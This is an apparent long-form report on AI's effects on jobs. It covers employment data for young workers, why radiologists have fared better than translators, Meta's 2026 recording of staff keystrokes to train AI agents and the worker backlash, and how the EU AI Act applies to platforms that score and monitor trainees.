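The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, has repeatedly looked for signs of AI's effects in national employment data. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the lab's first report, from October 2025, found little change in the mix of occupations in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. TechTarget's *AI's effect on jobs not what expected, Yale study finds* adds that the mix was changing at about the same pace as when personal computers and the internet arrived. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI use and employment.

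These findings hardly conflict with the payroll study, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the tracker's sample in November 2022. If 57% of them had exposed jobs and those jobs fell by 11%, the loss would be about 0.5% of all employment, which would barely change a measure that covers workers of every age.

Unemployment figures can also miss the change, because someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined a monthly government survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among these graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result held when people who wanted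 a job but did not count as unemployed were included. This is good evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

Government records give the payroll study some support. In a 2026 Census Bureau paper, the economist Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry, with fewer young people entering exposed industries. These records cover far more employers than ADP's, but they show a worker's industry, not occupation, so they can't be used to distinguish a young receptionist from a young programmer at the same software firm.

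The evidence that young people are getting fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI is fairly strong, at least in American white-collar industries. AI probably contributed to the decline, especially from 2024 onwards, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. A shortage of junior posts doesn't show that young people's skills are getting worse, although it raises the question of who will train future experts.

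### A study that could separate the explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the ideal data for checking their result would cover every job in the country, with frequent updates and each worker's age and occupation. That would remove doubts about ADP's customers, but it would not separate AI from its rivals. For that, chance has to decide which firms get more AI. A government could work with an AI supplier as follows:

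1. Choose several hundred local labour markets and draw lots to decide which will receive offers of heavily subsidised AI agents.
2. Within the chosen areas, draw lots again to decide which firms get an offer.
3. Record how staff use AI at every firm in the study, separating automation use from complementary use.
4. Follow hiring, departures and pay by age and occupation for at least four years, the time a change in hiring takes to work through the 22-to-25 group.

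Firms with and without an offer in the same area would face the same interest rates, recruit from the same pool of graduates and, on average, be equally likely to allow remote work. A lasting difference in junior hiring would therefore be due to the extra AI or to chance. Comparing firms without an offer across the two kinds of area would show whether young people whom one employer did not hire found similar work at another.

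The study would still miss any cut in hiring that all firms made because they expected AI to improve. Firms not offered the subsidy could also buy AI themselves, so the subsidy would have to be large enough to create a meaningful difference in use between the two groups. Denmark's registers already record almost everything else the study would need, including each employee's occupation, hours, pay and employer every month.

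## Radiologists and translators: two professions that were expected to shrink

Payroll studies sort hundreds of occupations into a few broad groups, which can hide large differences between professions. Translators and radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, do work that machines learned to do early. Today American hospitals cannot find enough radiologists, while translators are losing work and pay.

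### Hinton's advice, ten years later

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because he expected algorithms to read medical images better than doctors before long. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 trainee posts, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Average pay was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so real pay rose by about 9%. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* gives a higher 2025 average of $571,000.

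Radiologists' pay might well have risen without any AI, so these figures do not show that AI made radiologists more valuable. Issue Number One (2026), a site run by a New York journalism school, reports that demand for scans has outgrown the workforce because the American population is ageing and cancer rates are rising. Radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so supply responds slowly.

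Some reports of a shortage concern radiologic technologists rather than radiologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, says the San Francisco Bay Area is short roughly 600 technologists. Technologists perform scans but do not interpret them, so software that reads images does not affect most of their work.

Hinton was wrong about the first ten years, but a doctor who starts training now may still be working in the 2060s. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an economist who thinks most jobs are reasonably safe unless AI makes a "quantum leap" towards general human ability.

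### What AI may read alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by 2025. Almost all of them assist a licensed physician, who still has to read the scan and sign the report. To sell such an aid, a company has to show that the software matches products already on the market. Software that works without a doctor must also detect and reject scans it cannot handle. One of the few products to pass, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may examine only adults with no earlier diagnosis of that damage, and has to refer the patient to a specialist if the picture is poor.

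Europe went further in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara received the first certificate for AI that can complete a breast-screening examination alone, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026). European programmes have every mammogram read twice, although Vara estimates that about 97% are normal. Its software may now report the clearly normal ones, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate does not cover patients with symptoms.

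If the software cleared half of 1,000 examinations without a radiologist and two radiologists read each of the rest, they would do 1,000 readings instead of 2,000. The AI replaces radiologists in this part of the job, although a programme that is short of them may need every hour it saves. Ofonagoro (2026) explains in *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* that Vara has built a system to monitor the AI's readings. However, Constantin notes that the company's main study tested a different way of using the software, so it is not direct evidence that this use is safe.

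In the United States, companies are working on AI that drafts whole reports. In June, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a system that would write preliminary reports on chest X-rays, covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). In November, a second company announced the same status for its report-drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Breakthrough status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

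Malpractice insurers are another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and one software fault could harm many patients. Works in Progress reports that policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR avoids this problem by agreeing to pay for its software's mistakes if the clinic followed the rules for using it.

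### The rest of a radiologist's job

In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised examinations, changed scanner settings, taught trainees, and discussed results with other doctors and occasionally with patients. Talking to colleagues took only about 18% of their time. One reader objected that the total included meals, as well as teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists never do. Radiologists who mainly read scans probably spend most of the working day on that work, so their other duties protect their jobs less than the 36% figure suggests.

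Unusual cases also need a person. Most tools detect a single problem in a single type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital where nobody has tested them. One radiologist described a tool that flags surgical staples as bleeding, a mistake that a doctor who knows the patient has had an operation would not make. The new report-drafting systems cover far more conditions, so this obstacle may shrink.

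Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can also slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which alerts are false. Doctors may also trust the tools too much. In a 2004 trial, breast-screening specialists who used an early detection program found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a separate group without it found 68%. Many of those using the program seemed to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the image showed no cancer. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that trainees still need to understand a task before they can safely delegate it.

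### Translators since Google Translate

In a 2025 study, the Oxford economic historians Llanos-Paredes and Frey examined how machine translation affected translators in 695 local labour markets across the United States. Google Translate became a phone app in 2010 and caught on more in some places than in others. They found that translator employment did worse where people used it more. In *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs for translators and interpreters would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. This figure does not measure how many people lost their jobs.

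Places where Google Translate was popular may have differed in other ways, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, which affects how much people use the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Both checks supported the result, although nobody can fully prove the assumption behind an instrumental variable.

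Frey adds that the US translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, an increase of about 10%. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period. Unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation, revenue fell in real terms, so they don't show a growing industry that needed fewer people.

The number of American translators and interpreters has dropped markedly in five years, and their share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak, according to *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times newsletter from June 2026. For the first time, their typical pay is consistently below the average for all workers. These figures leave out freelancers, who have probably done worse. New translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

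As recently as June 2024, Michigan Public (2024), an American radio station, used translators as an example of a profession that AI had failed to destroy. Citing radiologists for the same purpose now may also prove premature.

Headcount alone can be misleading. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. China has about 6.9 million translators and the number is growing by 0.9% a year, yet the industry's output fell in 2025. Peng points out that the output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation.

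### Paid to correct the machine

Many agencies now pay freelancers to check and correct machine-translated subtitles, which the trade calls post-editing, rather than translate from scratch. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made this change. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator said agencies cut per-word rates for legal, financial and academic translation by about half.

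Post-editing is not necessarily easier than translating. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, has to study the original and the machine's version side by side, and calls this "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Čermoch finds it boring because the creative part has gone. Many experienced translators refuse to do it, and less skilled people take their place.

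The change in translation is closer to Braverman's account of skilled work broken into cheaper pieces than to deskilling. It also only half fits the theory of Autor and Thompson. Machines took over the expert part of the job and pay fell, as Autor and Thompson would predict, but employment fell too. This is probably partly because more companies now accept machine translations without a human check.

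Four translators give similar accounts in 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a Chinese magazine feature. Rates for written translation have fallen from 350–500 yuan per 1,000 characters to 150–200 yuan or less. Beginners used to learn on cheap, simple orders, but clients now want years of experience, which beginners have no way to get. Besides AI, the causes include the pandemic, which stopped most conferences, and cutbacks by foreign companies in China.

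### Why the outcomes differ

Translation and radiology differ in several ways, and almost all of these differences favour radiologists, so comparing the two professions cannot show how much each difference matters. Differences within each profession are more informative.

The simplest explanation is that machines do more of a translator's job than of a radiologist's. According to Peng, Chinese companies deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs with no human work and have people post-edit about 40%. In the United States, by one 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Radiologists' employment therefore does not yet show what happens when software does most of the reading. But the share of a job that machines do depends on what regulators and buyers will accept as well as on what the software can do.

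Clients have long paid extra for human translation in law and medicine, where mistakes are expensive, according to Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*. One of the Chinese translators, Anna, moved her company into medical work and now charges up to 8,000 yuan for a day's interpreting. A day cost 3,500 yuan in 2017, though the higher price is for top assignments from direct clients. This is decent evidence that the risk of expensive mistakes protects jobs, but only if buyers know about the risk. Clients who cannot read the other language may never notice a mistake, and Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that experts warn mistakes get harder to find as machine translations sound more natural.

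Licensing protects radiologists more directly. An American hospital generally needs a doctor's signature on a scan, but anyone can publish a machine translation. Doctors' long training also limits how many people can compete for the work. But licensing is hard to separate from accuracy, since regulators insist on a doctor partly because the software still fails on unfamiliar scans. Vara's certificate shows that regulators will relax the rule for easy cases once they are satisfied with the safeguards.

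Demand grew in both fields. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose 60%. As a rough estimate, 60% more scans would have needed about 26% more of radiologists' time if productivity had risen 27% for every kind of scan, and about 19% less if it had risen 98%. Works in Progress says that no radiologists were laid off.

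Cheap translation has also created enormous demand, and Google Translate alone now handles about a trillion words a month. Hardly any of that work goes to people, although it did when a person still checked each machine draft. Those hybrid services cost about 40% less than ordinary translation, and clients ordered more, though they would have had to order 67% more words to spend as much as before. By the demand formula, lower prices can save jobs only if the extra work still needs people, as it did when radiology went digital and every extra scan needed a radiologist. Most extra translations are now done without a translator. This explanation fits the evidence better than the others, and it also explains why translators' prospects worsened when companies began to drop the human check.

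Who pays for the work also affects what professionals can charge. The doctors who order scans do not pay for them, and patients often pay only part of the cost, so radiologists face little pressure to charge less. From 2001, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used detection software. By 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of mammograms, although a study of 43 clinics found that those with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. Translation agencies, by contrast, pay freelancers directly, and they cut freelancers' rates as soon as machine translation could produce a first draft.

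Medicare is again paying for AI, and hospitals can now bill it when software checks chest scans they have already taken for lung nodules and heart-disease risk, according to *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools* (Yesil, 2 December 2026). Such payments add to the work around each scan. If insurers instead paid radiologists less for checking an AI draft than for reading a scan from scratch, radiologists would face the same pressure on pay as translators, even if the law still required their signature.

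## Meta's recording of employees' work to train AI agents

In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began recording the clicks and keystrokes of its American staff to train AI agents that operate a computer. Machine-translation systems learned largely from translations that people had already published, but developers of these agents have no similar supply because hardly anyone publishes such detailed records of their work.

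### From launch to suspension

Reuters reported Meta's plan, called the Model Capability Initiative, on 21 April. Software on work computers would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. According to an internal memo, Meta's models struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*), and staff could help "simply by doing their daily work" (Ars Technica, 2026, *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use*). Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for anything other than training its models.

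When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which compiles press reports, also quotes him describing a company where "our agents primarily do the work" and staff direct, review and improve them. On 23 April Meta announced that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people, and it made the cuts on 20 May. The system had only started learning in April, so it cannot have taken over those jobs by May. But the remaining employees had good reason to wonder how many of them Meta would need to direct its agents.

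Employees objected that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme. The total later passed 1,800, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

Meta made some concessions in June. In a new memo, it acknowledged concerns about personal data, battery life and control over recording, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. Staff could now pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask to leave the programme, but only a narrower group would get a full opt-out, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*.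 The petitioners still wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

A Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recorded data. A security notice listed 45,000 data tables that included full prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and paused the programme on 22 June while it investigated.

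In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it resumed. The company has not said how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them.

### How a recording becomes training data

Meta has not published its method either, but developers commonly train such agents by imitation. For an employee who books a meeting room, it could work like this:

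1. The software saves a screenshot of the calendar together with what the employee did next, such as clicking on the "Room" menu.
2. A filter removes passwords and other private material, as far as it can recognise them.
3. A person or another model labels the whole sequence with its goal, such as "book a room for six people at two o'clock".
4. During training, the model receives the goal, the current screen and the earlier actions, and predicts the next action.
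5. The training software compares the prediction with what the employee really did, and adjusts the model to make that action more likely.
6. Developers test the model on new tasks in a practice copy of the calendar, where they can check whether it booked the right room.

The fifth step usually minimises a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the employee's real action. If the model thought there was a 20% chance that she would click on the "Room" menu, the loss is 1.61. If training raises that to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. Over many employees and many screens, the model learns which actions usually follow which situations, including how people recover from a wrong click.

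*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes an older office version of this practice, in which software records an employee copying data between forms and then builds a bot that repeats the steps. It also cites the customer-support assistant that learned from top agents' chats.

Clicks alone contain little professional expertise. A recording shows that an employee picked a room on the third floor, but not that she picked it because the client uses a wheelchair. The data include her reason only if she types it somewhere, such as in a message to a colleague. Conversations and prompts are therefore far more valuable for training than mouse movements, and far more sensitive. Meta justified its programme as a way to teach models about dropdown menus, but the data exposed in June could have taught them much more.

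### Stopwatches and hourly rates

Employers were trying to record what workers knew long before computers. In the early twentieth century, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record every stage of every job. He wanted to codify what he called a "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge" that workers had passed on by word of mouth. Managers then told workers what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Workers went on strike at some of the workplaces that adopted his methods.

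In her Straits Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), Sarah O'Connor argues that employers now need more cooperation from workers than Taylor did. Her example is the investment firm Bridgewater, which tried using general-purpose models to find relevant information in news stories and financial documents, a routine job for its staff. The models were right only about half the time, and better prompts did not help because experts could not put their judgement into words. Bridgewater then used its experts and its own data to train a smaller model further, and accuracy rose to about 85%. Ford, which appears on lists of companies that regretted replacing people with AI, rehired veteran engineers partly to improve its automated quality systems.

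Meta's software can record employees who would rather not take part, much as Taylor's managers did. Those recordings may be enough to teach an AI agent to use dropdown menus, but an unwilling expert who has to explain or correct something can easily do it badly.

AI companies also buy expertise openly, paying doctors, lawyers and bankers by the hour, usually through intermediaries, to write tasks for models and grade the answers. Typical rates run from $20 to $200 an hour, according to a report by the American television programme 60 Minutes, cited by Token Runner. Mercor, one of the intermediaries, advertises $60 to $180 an hour for finance experts and says it pays out more than $2 million a day. At an average of $100 an hour, that would buy 20,000 hours of work, or a full day from about 2,500 people.

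This supports the economist Daron Acemoglu's point, made on the same programme, that these jobs are few compared with the number of people AI will replace. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, calls the change a natural evolution of human work. The jobs can also be short-lived. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI told its AI tutors that it no longer needed most of the generalists, and at least 500 people lost their jobs. xAI said it would hire more specialists instead.

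Unlike paid trainers, who at least know what they are selling, to whom and for how much, Meta's employees knew only that the recordings would train agents, and nobody asked them what payment they wanted.

### Paying someone to train her replacement

In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) begin with the Meta case and model a worker whose cooperation is needed to train a system that will take her job. She can shirk and produce nothing, cooperate by working in a way that the system can learn from, or obstruct. A worker who obstructs produces as much as before but teaches the system little, for example by handling customers on unrecorded channels or leaving out the reasons for unusual decisions.

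The result depends on the worker's rent, the economists' term for how much more the job is worth to her than her best alternative. In an invented example, a claims handler has a rent of $20,000. Shirking for a month would save her effort she values at $2,000, but it would also carry a 10% risk of dismissal, an expected loss of $2,000. The gain and the expected loss are equal, so the job is just valuable enough to keep her working.

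Her employer now installs an AI system that learns from her work. Each month that she cooperates, there is a 5% chance that the system finishes learning and takes over. If she obstructs instead, there is a 3% chance that her employer notices and dismisses her.

| Her choice | Cost of effort | Expected loss from losing the job | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirk | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
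| Obstruct | $2,000 | $600 | $2,600 |
| Cooperate | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

She now does best by shirking, because hard work no longer protects her job as well as it did. If the employer raised her pay until the job was worth $40,000 more than her alternative, shirking and cooperating would each cost her $4,000, but obstructing would cost only $3,200. No pay rise can make cooperating her best choice, because she is less likely to lose the job by obstructing than by cooperating, whatever the job is worth. The employer would have to train the system more slowly or get better at catching obstruction.

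A bonus solves both problems. If the employer pays her $20,000 when the system is ready, that makes up for losing a job worth $20,000. Cooperating then costs her only the $2,000 of effort, which is less than obstructing would cost her and no more than shirking would. The employer can keep her wage the same and train the system as fast as the technology allows. Gans and Landry's main practical result is that a bonus equal to the rent the worker would earn without AI removes the slowdown.

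Without such a bonus, their model implies that a worker who trains her replacement can be better off than if AI did not exist, because the employer has to pay her more to keep her working. A system that learns slowly can even create a job that pays more than it produces, since the worker is also building an asset for the firm. But if the system learns fast, the firm may decide that the necessary wage is too high and hire nobody, so the job disappears even though no machine has learned to do it.

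The bonus is harder to arrange in practice. Once the system works, the employer saves money by denying that the worker's help made the difference, so the worker has to be able to trust or enforce the promise of a bonus. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma*, mentions that an employer could also offer redeployment or retraining, though Gans and Landry did not study these options.

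The model also fits Meta less well than it fits a small claims department. When thousands of people are supplying recordings, one employee's recordings hardly affect when an agent is ready. She therefore gains little by obstructing, and Meta would gain little by paying her a bonus. Employees have more influence when they object as a group, so it is not surprising that the resistance at Meta took the form of a petition.

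Some evidence suggests that people hold back their data when they learn what it is for. In an online experiment, Cullen and colleagues showed half of the participants a video explaining that records of work, including their own survey answers, can train AI. The others saw a similar video that left this out. In a later version with 971 participants, 41% of the informed group turned down a $10 bonus for letting their survey data be used, compared with 25% of the others, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Many participants earned extra income from surveys, so an AI that answers surveys threatened that income. The result may not carry over to workplaces, because refusing $10 is much easier than defying an employer.

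*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which knowledge workers decided whether to let people or AI systems reuse materials containing their expertise. Participants thought about helping others when people would reuse the material, but worried about losing control and being replaced when AI would reuse it.

### Consent when refusing could cost the job

An employee who can refuse only by resigning has not consented in any strong sense. Meta's staff had even less freedom to refuse than usual, because they learned of the recording in the same week as the layoffs. Employers can answer that all jobs come with conditions staff do not choose, and that anyone who objects can work elsewhere.

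That answer assumes other employers offer something different. In an OECD survey that Cullen and colleagues cite, about 90% of American firms said they monitored workers in some way. Three-quarters of firms collected data through monitoring, and 90% of those firms did not let workers opt out. Meta's staff had also taken their jobs before the programme existed, so they could not weigh the recording against the salary as a new recruit can. The choice is much harder for an employee with a mortgage and a work visa.

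Meta's promise to make the recording optional if it resumes would answer much of this objection, provided that managers cannot see who has refused. If they can, employees who expect another round of layoffs may sign up to look cooperative.

### Who owns what a worker knows

Employers have a reasonable claim to the recordings because they pay for the hours, own the computers and already own the documents and code that staff produce. *Workers Are Afraid AI Will Take Their Jobs* warns that a company may claim every keystroke and idea that an employee enters into its AI system. A better tool may also help the employees who trained it, since they can shape it to suit their own work.

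An employer may own the reports its workers write, but it does not own their ability to write more. Until now this distinction rarely mattered, because skilled workers took their abilities with them when they left, and the company had to keep paying someone for that expertise. But the company keeps a model trained on their work after they leave. Workers may have learned much of what the model copies at university or in earlier jobs, at their own or someone else's expense.

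Her own claim has limits too. Colleagues taught her some of what she knows, and the employer paid her while she learned it. IFOW's *Economic Sovereignty and the Question of Post-Deployment Training* (2026), from a British institute that studies work, describes workplace know-how as both individual and collective, which makes the proceeds hard to divide. Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work* includes a proposal to give workers part-ownership of systems trained exclusively on their data, so that a surgeon might retire on the returns from machines that use her skills. The paper acknowledges that one person's contribution may be hard to measure.

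In the first version of Cullen and colleagues' survey, 70% of the workers who had seen the video about AI training wanted the right to sell their own data. The economists' model suggests that this right could backfire. For example, if two claims handlers know mostly the same things, a system trained on either one's recordings might be worth $90,000 to their employer, and a system trained on both might be worth $100,000. If they bargain separately, the employer can tell each handler that it already has the other's recordings, so a second set would add only $10,000. If the employer splits that amount evenly with each handler, they get $5,000 each, or $10,000 in total. If they bargain together, the employer has no system unless they agree, so an even split with the employer gives them $50,000 in total.

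Each sale also makes the employer less dependent on the other handler when they next discuss wages. Cullen and colleagues therefore favour collective ownership, which in their model leaves both workers and firms better off than they would be without AI. The model leaves out disagreements among workers, which could be serious if only some expect to keep their jobs. It also matters whether the employer can buy similar expertise elsewhere. Meta could hire contractors to click through dropdown menus, but Bridgewater would struggle to find outsiders with its experts' judgement.

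Even if workers do not own the recordings, they could ask to be paid for them. An employer may reply that their salaries already cover everything they do at work. That argument is more convincing for a few recorded clicks than for recordings that help eliminate their jobs, because nobody could have taken that use into account when agreeing on the salary.

### Other people on the screen

An employee's consent would not cover everyone whose information appears on her screen. A colleague may write to her about an illness, or a client may send confidential plans. Meta's 30-minute pause helps when she knows something sensitive is coming, but she can't pause the software for a message she doesn't expect. The same problem arises with paid trainers. Roytburg mentions reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real work from previous jobs, with instructions to remove confidential material first.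 The contractors agreed to this and were paid, but their former employers and clients presumably neither agreed nor received any payment.

Filters and access limits reduce the risk, and Meta said it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards. But two months after the launch, staff across the company could open private conversations. Even if nobody did, the safeguards had failed in their basic purpose of restricting access.

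Employees also have to trust that the company will keep to its stated purpose. The recordings that train an agent can also show how long someone took over lunch or how slowly she types, and a manager might use that information to choose whom to lay off. Meta promised not to use the data in other ways, but a later management could change the policy. Many American employers already collect enough data to judge people by. In the OECD survey, 72% of firms monitored the speed of work and 55% the content of communications. IFOW also warns that after training, "the learning can't be taken back", since deleting a recording is much easier than removing what a model learned from it.

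### What unions and employees have won

Unions have asked employers to restrict the use of work data for AI, and O'Connor reports that some trade unionists are discussing how to use the bargaining power their members have because their knowledge is hard to codify. Unions have won the most in Hollywood. The screenwriters' 2023 contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. It does not settle whether studios may train models on scripts, and the union only reserved the right to argue that they may not. The same year, the actors' union won a rule requiring studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and pay for it. Because a replica copies one identifiable person, it is much easier to decide who should consent and be paid than it is for an agent trained on thousands of people's clicks.

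The petition probably led Meta to introduce the pauses and limited opt-outs, since the company did so after weeks of protest and said it had heard employees' concerns. But Meta suspended the recording only after the data leak.

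## European rules for systems that train, score and monitor workers

Meta recorded only its American staff. In the European Union, an employer that scores or records its workers must comply with the AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, and with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. Some countries also give elected staff representatives a say. Most of these rules deal with data and fair treatment, and very few protect workers' skills or govern who teaches them.

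Suppose a German insurance company hires twelve graduates to become claims assessors and trains them on a teaching platform:

1. The platform gives each trainee invented claims, such as a burst pipe in a flat that had stood empty for two months, and asks whether the policy covers the damage.
2. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100.
3. A webcam films the trainee's face, and software infers how engaged she is.
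4. The platform combines scores and engagement into a ranking for the manager, who promotes two of the twelve.

### What can go wrong

The score may not measure how well someone assesses claims. A model might reward long, confident answers, for example. Even a fairly good score produces a poor ranking. If scores and real ability both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of *r* between them, the chance that the higher-scoring of two trainees is really the better one is

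1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

At a correlation of 0.5, the platform puts one pair in three in the wrong order. At 0.8, it still gets about one pair in five wrong.

These errors may affect some trainees more than others. A trainee who writes German as a second language may understand the policy but lose points for her phrasing. Software that estimates engagement from faces may misjudge someone who has a squint or looks away to think.

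The ranking also counts mistakes made during practice, so a trainee who attempts difficult claims and averages 60 ranks below one who sticks to easy claims and averages 90, even though the first trainee may be learning more.

The company may also use the platform so that senior assessors spend less time checking trainees' work. But a mentor does more than teach, which only some AI tools do well. She knows which builders inflate their estimates, and she can speak up for a trainee whose scores are misleading. Without her, a trainee who is ranked eighth may have nobody to appeal to, because the manager can blame the ranking and the supplier can say that the employer chose how to use it.

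### When the AI Act treats training software as high-risk

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. An annex lists high-risk uses, including some in education and employment.

The education entry covers software that evaluates what people have learned, but its text on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to "educational and vocational training institutions". The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of official examples, classes software that grades tests towards a final evaluation as high-risk, but not a language app that people choose for themselves and that leads to no certificate. An insurer is not obviously a training institution, although a company academy that awards recognised qualifications might be.

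The employment entry fits the platform better, because it covers systems that employers use to decide promotions or evaluate performance. The European Commission's employment examples include a high-risk system that a law firm uses to allocate cases, with a score based partly on whether associates take part in voluntary training. Software that assesses voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee appears to fall outside the rules. The insurer's platform is closer to the law firm's system, but it would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties if the training were voluntary and only the trainee saw her results.

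Under draft guidelines, a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026). The Act has exceptions for minor tasks, such as polishing the wording of a promotion report that a manager has already finished, but they do not apply to software that profiles people, as this ranking does.

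The supplier of a high-risk platform must design it so that people can oversee it, and the employer must assign that oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the platform (SpringLex, 2024). A trainee who believes that a decision based on the ranking has harmed her fundamental rights can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

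None of this lets her refuse to use the platform. The Act also requires suppliers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no minimum correlation between a training score and later performance. A supplier could meet the requirement by showing that its scores agree with human markers' scores, even if the markers are poor judges of who will do the job well.

### The webcam

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice (Lewis Silkin, *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices*, 2025). Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

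The ban does not cover physical states such as tiredness, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, and it may not cover software that records only where the eyes point. The platform goes further and infers from a face whether someone is interested or bored. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on banned practices treat using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited. The insurer should therefore assume that its webcam feature is illegal, though the supplier might argue that engagement is not an emotion.

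The guidelines do allow emotion recognition for personal training if the employer's human resources staff do not receive the data, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. A trainee could use such software privately to practise calming an angry customer. But in the example, the results go to the manager who decides on promotion.

The supplier could easily avoid the ban by dropping the camera and estimating engagement from how long a trainee spends on each page and how often she skips an exercise, since such data are not normally biometric. The employer would learn much the same about her, but the high-risk rules would still cover the ranking.

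### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, EU lawmakers postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the official standards for high-risk AI, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament keeps up to date.

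| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy | Applies since 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Human oversight and notice to workers for high-risk systems in the annex | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
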